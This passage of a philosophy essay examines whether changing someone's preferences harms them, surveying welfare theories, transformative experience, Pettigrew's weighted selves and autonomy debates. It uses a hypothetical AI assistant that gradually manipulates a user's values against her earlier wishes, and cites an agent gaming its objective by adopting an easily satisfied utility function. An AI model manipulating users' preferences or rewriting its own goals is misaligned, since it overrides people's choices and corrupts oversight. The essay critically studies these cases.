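Dorsey (2019) instead accepts that Tom would have a higher welfare score with the pill but denies that this gives him a self-interested reason to take it. On his view, such reasons come from what is good for a person as things stand, which depends on what the person wants independently of the choice. Tom wants a life with Sam, so he has a reason to stay. He would benefit from the television only if he took the pill, so that benefit gives him no reason to take it.

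This would mean that nobody ever has a self-interested reason to change what he fundamentally wants. Yu finds that hard to believe and describes a man who badly wants to be taller. He can't grow, so he will stay frustrated unless he comes to want the height he has, and surely that gives him some reason to want it. Similarly, someone who longs to be a violinist but has no musical gift, and who would be happy as an engineer, seems to have a reason to want to be an engineer instead.

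Dorsey's position is also hard to reconcile with the reaction that makes it attractive. He considers an athlete who could give up his Olympic ambitions and take a pill that makes him content with being competent at shuffleboard, and calls this outcome "a terrible tragedy". But anyone who thinks this is a tragedy for the athlete presumably thinks he is worse off, and Dorsey has conceded that the athlete may be better off. *The Desire Machine* contains a similar complaint about theories that imply we should avoid the machine even though we would be better off inside it. If what I should do for my own sake doesn't depend on how well off I will be, it is unclear what it depends on.

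In any case, Dorsey's view is about what Alice has reason to choose. It doesn't imply that the assistant left her worse off.

### Neutral about new desires

Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that summing theorists have misunderstood why it is good for people to get what they want. On his view, it is good for me to have the wants I already have satisfied, but this doesn't make it good for me to have as many satisfied wants as possible. His slogan is that we are "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Krister Bykvist and other philosophers have since developed such views, which we can call *preference-affecting*.

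In Tom's case, this means ignoring the 90, because those desires will exist only if he takes the pill, and the 40, because those desires will exist only if he refuses. That leaves his present desires, which count as +20 if he refuses and −20 if he takes the pill. He is therefore worse off with the pill, and making it stronger wouldn't change that.

This is much closer to what Alice seems to mean. She counts her later contentment when she says no, but she doesn't see why satisfying a wish the assistant gave her should make up for frustrating one she already had. Christoph Fehige makes the same point with a sillier example, in which we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this benefits Kate.

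But if only the desires a person has now count as existing, we get ordinary prudence wrong. A teenager who never thinks about old age will want a pension one day, so saving on her behalf now is good for her. Or suppose a stranger has already put the pill in Tom's coffee, and we know that by morning he will want a television more than anything. Ordering him one tonight would be kind, even though he doesn't want it yet.

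We can handle both examples by counting only the desires that a person will have whatever we do. The teenager will want her pension anyway, and Tom will want his television whether or not we order one. For the stranger with the pill, Tom's desire for a television doesn't count, because it depends on what the stranger does. This is the result we wanted, but it makes how well Tom's life goes depend on who is assessing it. As bystanders, we have to count the new desires, so his life scores 70 with the pill and 60 without it, and we must call the pill a benefit. If Tom can't stop the stranger, he is a bystander too, so the theory implies that he should hope the pill is in the coffee, even though the theory was meant to respect the attachments that the pill would remove.

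We might instead go by the desires the person actually ends up with. Tom's desires will favour refusing the pill if he refuses it and having taken it if he takes it, so either choice turns out to have been for the best. A manipulator could accept this rule, since he satisfies it whenever the manipulation works.

Giving Tom a lifelong craving for something unobtainable would plainly be bad for him, so new frustrations ought to count even if new satisfactions don't. Fehige holds that satisfying a desire is never a positive good and only cancels the harm of having it. It follows that someone who gets everything she wants is no better off than if she had never been born, and that one unsatisfied desire makes her worse off. Fehige accepts this, but few others will want to.

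Milder versions also face objections. Most people think that introducing a friend to a hobby she will love for forty years does her good. On a preference-affecting view, it does so only if the hobby serves something she would have wanted anyway, such as company or not being bored. That will often be true, and perhaps she was always disposed to enjoy it. A newborn baby is a harder case. She has no desires about what happens to her in twenty years, but her death would deprive her of a great deal, which is difficult to explain if the desires she would have formed don't count.

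Barry modelled his slogan on Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan about people, "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The two views are hard to separate, because creating a person means creating all of her desires. Some will see this as an advantage. If new satisfaction could always make up for old frustration, it might be acceptable to kill a contented man and replace him with a happier one, which is rather like what the pill does to Tom's loves. But neutrality also implies that the happiness of future generations gives us no reason to bring them into existence. Human extinction might still be terrible for the people alive at the time, but the good lives that would have followed wouldn't add to the loss.

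Neutrality is also hard to make consistent. Most people would say that it is better to have a very happy child than a happy one. But if having either child is neither better nor worse than having no child, the two options seem equally good. The same problem arises with desires if we could give a girl either a mild liking for music or a passion that would delight her all her life. Defenders of a preference-affecting view have to explain how giving her either one can be neutral when the passion is clearly better.

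A compromise is to give desires that depend on the choice half their usual weight. Refusing the pill is then worth 20 + 20 = 40 to Tom, and taking it is worth −20 + 45 = 25, so he should refuse. If the pill brought him 130 instead of 90, taking it would be worth 45, so he should take it. This may be a sensible view of how much change people should accept, but it means Alice can object only that she gets too little happiness for the amount she is changed, and she would have to give way if the assistant could make her happy enough.

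### Worthwhile desires, and refusing to compare

Some of the revulsion at Tom's new life is surely a reaction to what he comes to want. *The Desire Machine* proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person more when its object is more worth wanting. If Tom's new pursuits deserve only three tenths of the usual weight, he gets 27 − 20 = 7 from taking the pill, compared with 60 from refusing it. Accepting this proposal means giving up the idea that a person's good depends only on what she wants, but many people never believed that.

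This proposal works less well if we change what the pill does. Suppose it gives Tom a passion for reading about science, which is hardly less worthwhile than philosophy. The 90 then counts in full, and the proposal implies that he should leave Sam for the library. So it explains why some changes are bad for people, but not what is bad about having one's attachments replaced. The proposal does suggest that Alice has lost something, since health is worth caring about. But she would have lost just as much if she had gradually stopped caring without an assistant's involvement.

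Another response is that we can't compare how well off Tom is with and without the pill, because he would be judging by such different standards. Even if that's true, it doesn't help anyone who wants to object. Arneson infers from this view that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. Tom's welfare would then give us no reason to stop him from taking the pill.

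### Perhaps he is better off

The alternatives fare badly, so hedonists and summing theorists can reasonably ask why we were so sure that the pill would harm Tom. When we imagine him taking it, we tend to imagine him missing Sam, even though he won't. We also think of Sam coming home to an indifferent husband, but that is bad for Sam rather than Tom. People make the same mistake about Nozick's machine, even though he tells them to set other people aside. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher turned the machine down because his girlfriend would be sad.

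They can also ask us to imagine Tom's case in reverse. A man has been happy for years with his television and his sermons, and someone offers him a pill that will make him love a wife, some friends and philosophy instead, but leave him slightly less satisfied overall. Many people who are appalled by Tom's pill will think this one would be good for the man, though it too replaces everything he cares about. If so, they should admit that they object to Tom's pill because they think some things are better to love than others, not because it replaces his desires.

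A hedonist can also object to slipping people pills. Outsiders are bad at judging what will make someone else happy, and anyone allowed to manipulate people for their own good would soon be doing it for other reasons. If such manipulation became common, people would stop trusting their friends and doctors. These are good reasons to insist on consent, and they probably cover every real case most of us will meet. But they aren't Alice's complaint. She accepts that she will be content, so she isn't worried that the assistant has misjudged what will make her happy.

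A more promising answer is that the assistant wronged her without making her worse off. Someone who secretly reads your diary, tells nobody and puts it back has wronged you, even if your life goes on as before. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused surgery wrongs him, even if the operation cures him. We already accept that the operation should be forbidden for the patient's sake even when it would be better for him, though this may seem odd. We would also try to stop the surgeon, so our objection isn't only to doing wrong ourselves.

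This lets Alice keep her objection without having to show that she is worse off. Even a hedonist about welfare can agree with her if he thinks something besides welfare matters in how we treat people. A utilitarian hedonist, who thinks only welfare matters, has to tell Alice that the assistant did her a favour if it was right about how happy she would be and nobody else suffered for it.

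## Should the earlier or the later self judge a change of preferences?

Someone who tells Alice that the assistant did her a favour is taking the soothed Alice's word for it. The earlier Alice would have called it a harm. With the scores from before, their disagreement looks like this:

| | Present life | Manipulated life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the earlier Alice | 6 | 2 |
| Judged by the soothed Alice | 3 | 9 |

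Both women are coherent and know how burgers affect people, so if one woman's judgment counts for more, it must be for some other reason.

### Going by the earlier self

The earlier Alice has an obvious claim to be the judge, because the assistant hasn't influenced her yet. She is also the only one who exists when somebody has to decide. People decide using the values they have, and it would be odd to blame Alice for not using values she thinks are mistaken.

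Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's to describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. If the earlier Derek is the judge, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him a poet for the rest of his life, however often he asks to stop.

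Going by the earlier self also protects manipulation once it has worked. After Alice has been soothed, she is the earlier self for any later change. If a friend wants to persuade her to care about her health again, the Alice who doesn't care gets to judge that change. Going by the earliest self instead would give a six-year-old the final say over her adult life, which nobody thinks is right.

### Choosing to become a vampire

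L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another reason to doubt the earlier self's judgment. Paul calls an experience transformative if it lets a person learn what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences or goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time.

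In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would be undead. All your friends and family have already become vampires, and they tell you it's amazing. Their testimony is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they are judging the change as vampires.

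Paul argues that people normally make such choices by asking what each outcome would be like for them. *Transformative Decision* (2018) describes the obstacle to this as an "epistemic wall" that imagination, testimony and scientific investigation can't get past. Someone who has never been a vampire can't put a value on being one, and even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to judge by her present preferences or the vampire's. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to find out what the outcome would be like. According to a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, even a choice that brings hardship has value because it reveals what it is like to live with the consequences.

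This argument does little to weaken the earlier Alice's claim to judge, because she has had carefree days before. Her change is almost purely a change in what she cares about, and *Transformative Decision* notes that Paul doesn't discuss changes of that kind at any length. Paul's suggestion wouldn't help the assistant's case either, because if the point is for you to decide whether to find out who you would become, somebody who makes you find out has taken that decision from you.

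### As judged by themselves

The later self also has a claim to be the judge, because she has to live the new life and, unlike the earlier self, has lived both. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein relied on the later self's judgment when they defended *nudges*, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves", meaning that people who had been nudged would consider themselves better off afterwards.

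Paul and Sunstein showed in 2019 that this test fails when the nudge changes the preferences of the person judging it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) illustrates the problem with a man who prefers to stay child-free because he values his friendships, his volunteering and his spare money. The government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and now would not give up being a parent. The nudge passes the test, even though the government gave him something he didn't want and relied on his coming to want it.

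If nobody had nudged him, he would probably have been glad of that too. So nudges towards and away from adoption could pass the test equally well. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, call the criterion indeterminate for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Sunstein had already seen a version of this difficulty. He allows, in a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, that a nudge can leave people "happy and possibly grateful" even if they hadn't wanted it.

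Some people want to make their own decisions, even bad ones. Pettigrew points out that we can respect this by asking whether they are glad they were nudged, as well as whether they are glad of what they chose. This refinement of the test is sensible for most nudges, but it doesn't help in Alice's case, because by stipulation she ends up endorsing the influence itself.

The later self can be a poor judge even when no one has manipulated it. Pettigrew adapts a case from Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah has decided to have a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She should obviously wait. Yet if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She can therefore correctly predict that she will be glad she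 conceived now, but that is a bad reason to do it.

### Asking both of them

We could require both selves to approve. The adoption nudge would then fail, and so would the soothing, because the earlier Alice prefers her present life by 6 to 2. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew proposes a similar condition as a rule of thumb. Pettigrew's version uses people's overall judgements, which already give some weight to how they see things at other times.

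This test seems much better than asking either self alone, but it gives each of them a veto. Suppose a shy man rates staying out of a choir at 5 and joining at 4.9, but would love it within a month. A friend who nags him into joining fails the test. That may be the right verdict on the nagging, but it is hard to believe that a difference of 0.1 should outweigh any amount of later delight.

A manipulator can also evade the test by changing Alice gradually. Suppose the assistant relieves a little of her worry each week. The first step barely harms her health, and she would welcome it both before and after. The slightly calmer Alice would welcome the next one. After fifty weeks, she has reached a life that the original Alice rates 2, without refusing any step. We can fix this by asking the original Alice about the whole sequence, provided that somebody knows where it will end.

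### Each self for its own life

Krister Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers a person who will prefer whichever life he doesn't have. If he marries he will wish he hadn't, and if he stays single he will wish he had married. We can put numbers on the case:

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by him if married | 4 | 6 |
| Judged by him if single | 8 | 5 |

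Each self recommends the other's life. Bykvist answers that prudence should consider how you feel about a life while leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. That leaves the married man's 4 for marriage and the single man's 5 for being single, so the man should stay single. The single man's 8 for marriage doesn't count, because he won't feel that way about marriage once he is married.

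Applying the rule to Alice means comparing 6 with 9, so the soothing comes out better. The rule rightly excludes the soothed Alice's 3, which is her opinion of a life she didn't lead. But the earlier Alice's 2 is an opinion she actually holds, and she holds it at the start of both lives. One could therefore accept Bykvist's point about hypothetical opinions and still want to count hers.

A related view divides a life by time and lets each self judge its own part. This is appealingly fair, since no self judges another's years. If Alice spends one year unsoothed, which she scores at 6, and nine years soothed, which she scores at 9 each, the total is 6 + 9 × 9 = 87, compared with 60 for ten years unsoothed.

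Carroll and colleagues cite a 2022 talk by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, *AI Safety and Preference Change*, as a source of purely philosophical arguments against judging each moment by the preferences held in it. Everyday cases also raise problems for the view. For example, a woman who has been a vegetarian on principle for fifty years might develop dementia, forget the principle, and ask for the ham that everyone else is having. On this view, her family should give it to her without hesitation. Perhaps they should give it to her, but most families would hesitate, and they would have a reason to.

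The view also leaves out how the parts of a life fit together. Carroll and colleagues mention Connie Rosati's thesis that the way we think of our life's storyline contributes to our well-being in its own right. In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) argues against what Bykvist calls diagonalism, roughly the idea that a person's attitudes at a time settle how well she is doing at that time. Moreno also tries to explain why diagonalism seems intuitive.

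In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. He argues that we risk incoherence if we let a person's preferences determine what is better for her and also let her desires determine what is good for her.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

If no single self should decide, perhaps all of a person's selves should have a say in the decision. Pettigrew defended this view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He recalls in *Choosing for changing selves I* that he wrote the book after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person facing such a choice as a collection of past, present and future selves with different values.

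The person should give each possible life an aggregate utility, U(w) = Σ αᵢuᵢ(w), where uᵢ(w) is the value that self i places on life w and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If she isn't sure how things will turn out, she maximises the expected value of U. The selves are the ones she has within the life being assessed, as specified in the passage from the book that *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* quotes. So Alice's future self is unsoothed in her present life and gives that life a 6, while in the manipulated life her future self is soothed and gives that life a 9.

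Suppose Alice was a keen runner ten years ago and would have rated the present life 7 and the manipulated life 1. Let her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Past self (0.2) | Present self (0.3) | Future self (0.5) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present life | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Manipulated life | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5.3 |

Alice should refuse. But if we change the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, her present life scores 6.1 and the manipulated life scores 6.8, so she should accept.

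The second set of weights is plausible, since most of us have many years ahead of us. If we give equal weight to the Alice of this year and to each of forty later Alices, the manipulated life scores (2 + 40 × 9)/41, or about 8.8, and her present objection barely affects the result. A manipulator who expects this rule to be used has a reason to manipulate people early, so that more of their later selves will approve.

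The manipulator can also make the soothing come out ahead by making the future self happier. With the original weights, this happens once the soothed Alice rates her life above 10.8, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. If the scale had no upper limit, any positive weight on the future self would be enough, provided the manipulator could make her happy enough, as we saw with Arneson's pill.

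Pettigrew could reply that the weights needn't be equal, and that a self produced by manipulation deserves little or no weight. If we ignore the soothed Alice and rescale the other weights, the manipulated life scores 1.6. This is surely what Alice would want. But the result no longer comes from the averaging alone, because we had to know already that the soothing was manipulation, and we can't learn that from the theory.

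The philosopher Goldstein ran into a similar difficulty when applying Pettigrew's rule to AI systems. An agent that maximises satisfaction across its present and future utility functions can cheat by adopting a utility function that is easy to satisfy. One of Goldstein's proposals is to penalise "utility sweetening". If sweetening means raising the scores of all outcomes, the penalty would not clearly apply to Alice's case. The soothing raises her score for one life from 2 to 9 but lowers her score for the other from 6 to 3, so she hasn't become easier to please in general.

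Another possible reply is that the rule is for Alice to use and doesn't permit anyone else to change her. A woman who gives her future selves a lot of weight may decide to have a child, but her sister may not decide it for her. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Pettigrew also draws on his theory to say when governments may nudge people, so he has to consider outsiders too. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he observes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

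Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's framework is a significant step forward, though they report that Paul was not convinced. They raise two relevant problems. First, a person's present utilities may already include her view of how much a future self's happiness should count. Alice gave the manipulated life a 2 after taking her later contentment into account, so adding the soothed Alice's 9 arguably counts that contentment twice. Second, if a person resets the weights at each decision, her plans can become inconsistent. The earlier Alice might give all her selves a fair share of the weight, and the soothed Alice might then give nearly all of it to herself.

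### A wiser Alice

Perhaps the judge should be a hypothetical Alice who is better placed to decide than the earlier or later Alice. The philosopher Richard Brandt described an ideal observer as a calm, unbiased and otherwise ordinary person who knows all the facts and can imagine them vividly. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

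Letting an idealized self judge is appealing because we already do this in small matters. If Alice is ordering lunch while drunk, we would rather know what she would choose sober. The nudge test also depends on what people would say if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time, and no biases or limits on their reasoning.

Nobody can interview an idealised self, and it is hard even to say what one would be like. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and whom we could nudge into paying £200. He resists because he cares much less about his retired self than about himself now. Some theorists consider this irrational and would remove it from his idealised self, who would then welcome the nudge. Others would leave it in, and his idealised self would not welcome the nudge. We therefore need a theory of rationality to know what the idealised self would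 prefer, and whoever chooses the theory may also determine the answer.

More importantly for Alice, there may be two ideal judges. Given perfect information and time to think, the earlier Alice will still refuse the soothing, and the soothed Alice will still approve of it, because it changed what she cares about but not what she believes. The philosopher Voorhoeve allows for this by defining a person's preference type as everything that determines how she would evaluate her situation after ideal deliberation. People care which type they have, and they can change their minds about which one they want. Voorhoeve thinks these facts together undermine the case for identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences.

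### Trying to care

In the cases so far, the earlier self has either guarded her values or lost them. But people also sometimes try to acquire values they don't have, which Agnes Callard calls aspiration in her book *Aspiration* (2018). A student in a music appreciation class may not yet be able to hear what is so good about a symphony. She thinks there is something to hear, and that her present reasons for listening are inadequate. She keeps listening, perhaps promising herself a reward for staying awake, until she comes to value the music for itself.

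Carroll and colleagues group Callard with Paul among philosophers who find no rational basis for decisions that change the self. But Callard locates the rationality in the long process of learning to care about something, which no single decision could capture. Someone learning to appreciate music can't fully justify the change in advance, but she isn't guessing blindly like the would-be vampire either. Nor is she in conflict with her later self, whom she expects to be a better judge of music and is working to become.

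This gives the later self authority that the earlier self has, in a sense, granted. It also explains why Alice's case feels so different from the music student's. Alice aspired to eat better when she asked the assistant for help, and it took her in the opposite direction.

But people can aspire to terrible things. A recruit to a violent sect may work for years to stop feeling pity, and it would be absurd to defer to his judgment about pity once he has succeeded. Aspiration also can't be necessary for a change to be legitimate, because many devoted parents came to love children through having one, without ever trying to change.

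### Glad of it afterwards

Those parents are part of a wider problem for Alice. People often welcome changes they would have refused if asked beforehand. Emigrants, for example, tend to take on some of the values of their new country, and many might have been dismayed to hear this before they left. If the earlier self had always decided, many people would have missed the things they now care about most.

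This should make us less confident in the earlier self, but how much it supports the later one depends on how often people are glad of bad changes. Suppose that 95 percent of people are glad of a change if it was good for them and 60 percent are glad if it was bad. If we start out 50 percent confident that a change was good, learning that the person is glad of it should raise our confidence to about 61 percent. Now suppose that an assistant aims at satisfaction and is so skilful that 95 percent are glad in either case. Learning that someone is glad should then leave our confidence at 50 percent.

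It also matters why the person would have refused. The shy man may have refused the choir because he wrongly expected people to laugh at his singing. He wanted company all along, so the change served something he already cared about. In such cases we can often side with the later self without overruling the earlier one, who would have agreed had they known more. Alice knew what would happen, including how content she would be, and still said no, so the happy emigrants and parents don't show that she was wrong.

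Some welcome changes can't be explained in this way, because the person really did come to want something new. Carroll and colleagues give two examples. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, but once his AI system has shown him enough conspiracy content, he wants more of it. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. In both cases the earlier self scores being left alone at 10 and the intervention at −100, while the later self scores them at −100 and 100.

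Many people would side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana, though some will think that Diana should be left in peace. A rule about which self came first or how strongly each self feels can't justify treating the two cases differently, because they are the same in both respects. Someone who wants to treat them differently might instead say that exercise is good for Diana whatever she thinks of it, or that conspiracy videos win Bob over by misleading him.

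## Does it matter how a preference came about?

Another difference is that Bob acquired his new preferences by watching what his AI system selected for him, while Diana acquired hers by exercising and finding that she was glad of it. This may be why many people trust Diana's later verdict and not Bob's. Perhaps Alice's contentment should also count for less because of how the assistant produced it.

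Philosophers usually discuss such cases as questions about autonomy or moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), autonomous agents are self-governing. So we can ask whether Alice still governs herself when she acts on a preference somebody else gave her.

### Endorsing what one wants

In an influential 1971 account, Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters which of their desires people want to be moved by, not how those desires came about. An unwilling addict, like Jeffrey's smoker, wishes that he wanted something else. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. For Frankfurt, this present attitude alone makes the craving his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not.

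Frankfurt later added that the person must be wholehearted about the desire and that it must fit with the rest of his mind. McKenna's *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) quotes Frankfurt as saying that once a person meets these conditions, how he came to have the desire makes no difference to his responsibility. Cyr's *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists* calls people who hold such views structuralists, because they think responsibility depends only on a person's psychological structure at the time. Their opponents, the historicists, think a person's past can matter too.

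The soothed Alice meets Frankfurt's conditions. She wants the burger, has no reservations about wanting it, and is glad to be free of her old worries.

### Beth and Ann

Alfred Mele, a historicist, asks us to imagine two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to work out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth's new zest for work surprises her, but on reflection she fully approves of it.

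*The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) explains that Beth now satisfies Frankfurt's 1971 conditions, because she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. A structuralist must therefore say that her devotion to philosophy is as much her own as Ann's is, which many people find hard to believe.

Historicists can say that the two women differ in their pasts. McKenna compares this to sunburn. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only the one the sun caused is a sunburn.

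Those who think a preference's history matters still have to say which histories are the wrong kind. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that stop her reflecting. Beth would have resisted, so her new devotion fails this test. Mele argues that it isn't autonomous because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess her values and decide whether to keep them, and left her with values she can't simply drop.

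Mele's requirement rules out certain pasts without requiring any particular one. He is cautious because of imaginary people such as Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and the power to shed any of them. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) takes no position on whether such a person is possible. If she is, she could apparently be responsible for her first action, although she has no past.

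It is less clear what historicists should say about Alice. On Christman's original test, her new indifference isn't autonomous, because the earlier Alice would have resisted the soothing. But Christman later changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when considering its history. The soothed Alice wouldn't, so her indifference counts as autonomous unless the soothing has also distorted her reflection. So the answer again depends on which Alice should judge.

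Mele's current condition doesn't cover Alice either. Among other things, it requires that the person's old values ruled out even a desire to do what she now does, and that recent manipulation changed those values suddenly and radically. Alice always had some desire for burgers, which is why she told the assistant to refuse her requests for them, and her worries faded gradually. Mele offers his condition as one way to lose responsibility, so there may be others, but someone who is sure about Beth can still reasonably be unsure about Alice.

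### Nobody chooses where their values came from

Structuralists reply that everyone's values have causes they didn't choose. Frankfurt says that we are "inevitably fashioned and sustained" by circumstances outside our control, and that it doesn't matter whether those circumstances include another person's designs. Ann's parents may have praised her only when she was working. If her devotion can still be her own, a structuralist will ask why Beth's can't be her own despite what the dean did.

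Some people also change as abruptly as Beth without being brainwashed. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report that defenders of this reply often mention new parents and religious converts, some of whom undergo radical changes they neither foresaw nor controlled. We don't usually deny that a new father's love for his daughter is his own.

A historicist can answer that Ann had no settled values for her parents to erase. She also had years to question what they taught her, while the brainwashers gave Beth no such chance. This seems a good answer for Ann, but it doesn't help with another of Mele's cases. A goddess who can predict everything creates a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. She never bypasses his abilities, because she does all her work before he has any. Many people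 still think he isn't responsible for the action, and historicists who agree need some other explanation.

De Marco and Cyr also describe a case without a manipulator. Natalie is a kind woman until an electromagnetic storm over her house gives her a killer's values overnight. If we think her new values aren't her own, our reason can't be what another person did. If Alice had lost her worries through a bump on the head, she could still say that she had no part in the change, but not that anyone had wronged her. So a theory of when a preference is one's own can explain only part of her objection to the assistant, and the rest depends on how the assistant behaved.

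Frankfurt and Mele argue mainly about responsibility, and John Martin Fischer has suggested that a manipulated person may be responsible without being autonomous. This seems plausible. If Beth neglects a sick friend because she is now so devoted to her work, the friend may reasonably blame her. But the dean can't use her devotion to justify the brainwashing. A structuralist about responsibility can therefore hold Beth responsible for the neglect while disapproving of what the dean did.

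Even if a preference isn't a person's own, it may be wrong to remove it. In Mele's example, Chuck enjoys killing people until manipulators give him the values of one of the kindest people on earth. Many people would deny Chuck credit for his later good deeds, but hardly anyone would want to change him back. Beth is a harder case because there was nothing wrong with her old values. Still, the dean could restore them only by brainwashing her over her present objections, and there is no other Beth whose wishes he could follow instead.

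Beth's new values might also become her own with time. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy depends on how a person keeps her values as well as how she acquired them. Suppose Beth learns what the dean did and, over ten years in which she is free to return to her old life, repeatedly decides not to. It would be odd to say that her love of philosophy is still only the dean's doing, though he will have influenced each of those decisions.

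### Sour grapes

People often come to want what they can get, without anyone deliberately giving them that preference. The fox in Aesop's fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences formed in this way adaptive, and used them to criticise utilitarianism. If people adjust their wants to fit their circumstances, their satisfaction doesn't show that those circumstances are good.

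Elster distinguished this unconscious process from deliberate *character planning*. Suppose two runners have ruined their knees. The first comes to think, without knowing why, that running was always dull. The second knows what she has lost, takes up swimming, and works at it until she loves it. Both end up content, but only the second chose to change what she wanted. Elster thought that the first runner's preference lacks autonomy. He also observed that unconscious adaptation tends to lower people's opinion of what they can't have, while planning tends to raise their opinion of what they can have.

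Franklin and colleagues justify this distinction with an argument from the philosopher Ben Colburn that people who don't notice the process that changed their preferences can't correctly understand why they have those preferences. On this view, hidden manipulation is unacceptable, but learning and character planning are fine.

Alice's change has features of both processes. Like the fox, she didn't choose to stop wanting what she had wanted, but the change was planned in the sense that the assistant's training led to it, even if no one intended it. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community in this position. In a passage that McKenna quotes, Robert Kane explains that its founder has conditioned the members since childhood to want only what they can have or do. They are thoroughly satisfied, and the founder calls the place the freest on earth. Kane replies that the members lack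 a deeper freedom, because their controllers created their purposes.

But unconscious adaptation can't always be a defect. Hardly anyone plans to love the landscape they grew up in, and many people who couldn't afford to travel have come to prefer it to places they never saw. Donald Bruckner argues, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person appraises them. If the first runner realises that his knee explains his opinion of running and is still happy to spend his weekends swimming, it is hard to see what is wrong with his preference.

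Bruckner's proposal seems right about the runner, whose injury changed his tastes but left him able to judge them. It is less helpful if the influence that changes a preference also changes how the person judges it. Alice approves of her new preference, but the soothing may have produced that approval too.

### People who are content with too little

*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) distinguishes Elster's worry about autonomy from a second line of criticism, by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. Both judge how well people are doing by what they can do and be, such as being healthy or getting an education, not by how satisfied they are. Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their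 situation. They then began to demand better services. Nussbaum infers that their earlier lack of complaint was a poor guide to what they were owed.

Most people will agree with her about the water. But somebody's influence also produced the women's later anger, so we can't trust it merely because it came later, or distrust their earlier contentment merely because it had a cause. Clean water is good for people whether or not they have learned to want it, and this explains the case better than where anyone's preferences came from. If the women had been well fed and healthy, few of us would mind that they had grown used to their lives.

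Serene Khader (2011) calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones. Khader denies that people with such preferences generally lack autonomy. A woman who eats last so that her husband will treat her well may be making a sensible bargain when she has few options. Treating her as incapable of choosing would therefore be a mistake, though we might try to get her better options.

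Alice doesn't fit this definition very well. Her new preference may well damage her health, but nobody deprived her of anything. We can't find out whether she would choose differently with better options, because salads were always available and she no longer wants them.

Discounting preferences because of their origin risks paternalism, since it gives people a way to overrule others who are content. For example, a doctor may hear a man who uses a wheelchair say that his life is going well, and attribute this to adaptation. The man may have adapted, but he also knows far more than the doctor about living with his disability. The doctor has also adapted, to a life of walking, and nobody discounts her preferences for that reason. Most of us could find something suspicious in how other people came to hold their values, especially when we dislike those values.

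We can reduce the danger by separating how much we trust a preference from whether we may override it. Someone who doubts that the village women are really content with dirty water can install a clean tap and leave them free to use it. If they are as content as they seem, this does them little harm. The same doubt wouldn't justify making them move to a town. In Alice's case, it might justify telling her what the assistant did and asking whether she wants her old reminders back, but it would hardly justify frightening her until she worries again.

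### Do people endorse opinions that someone planted?

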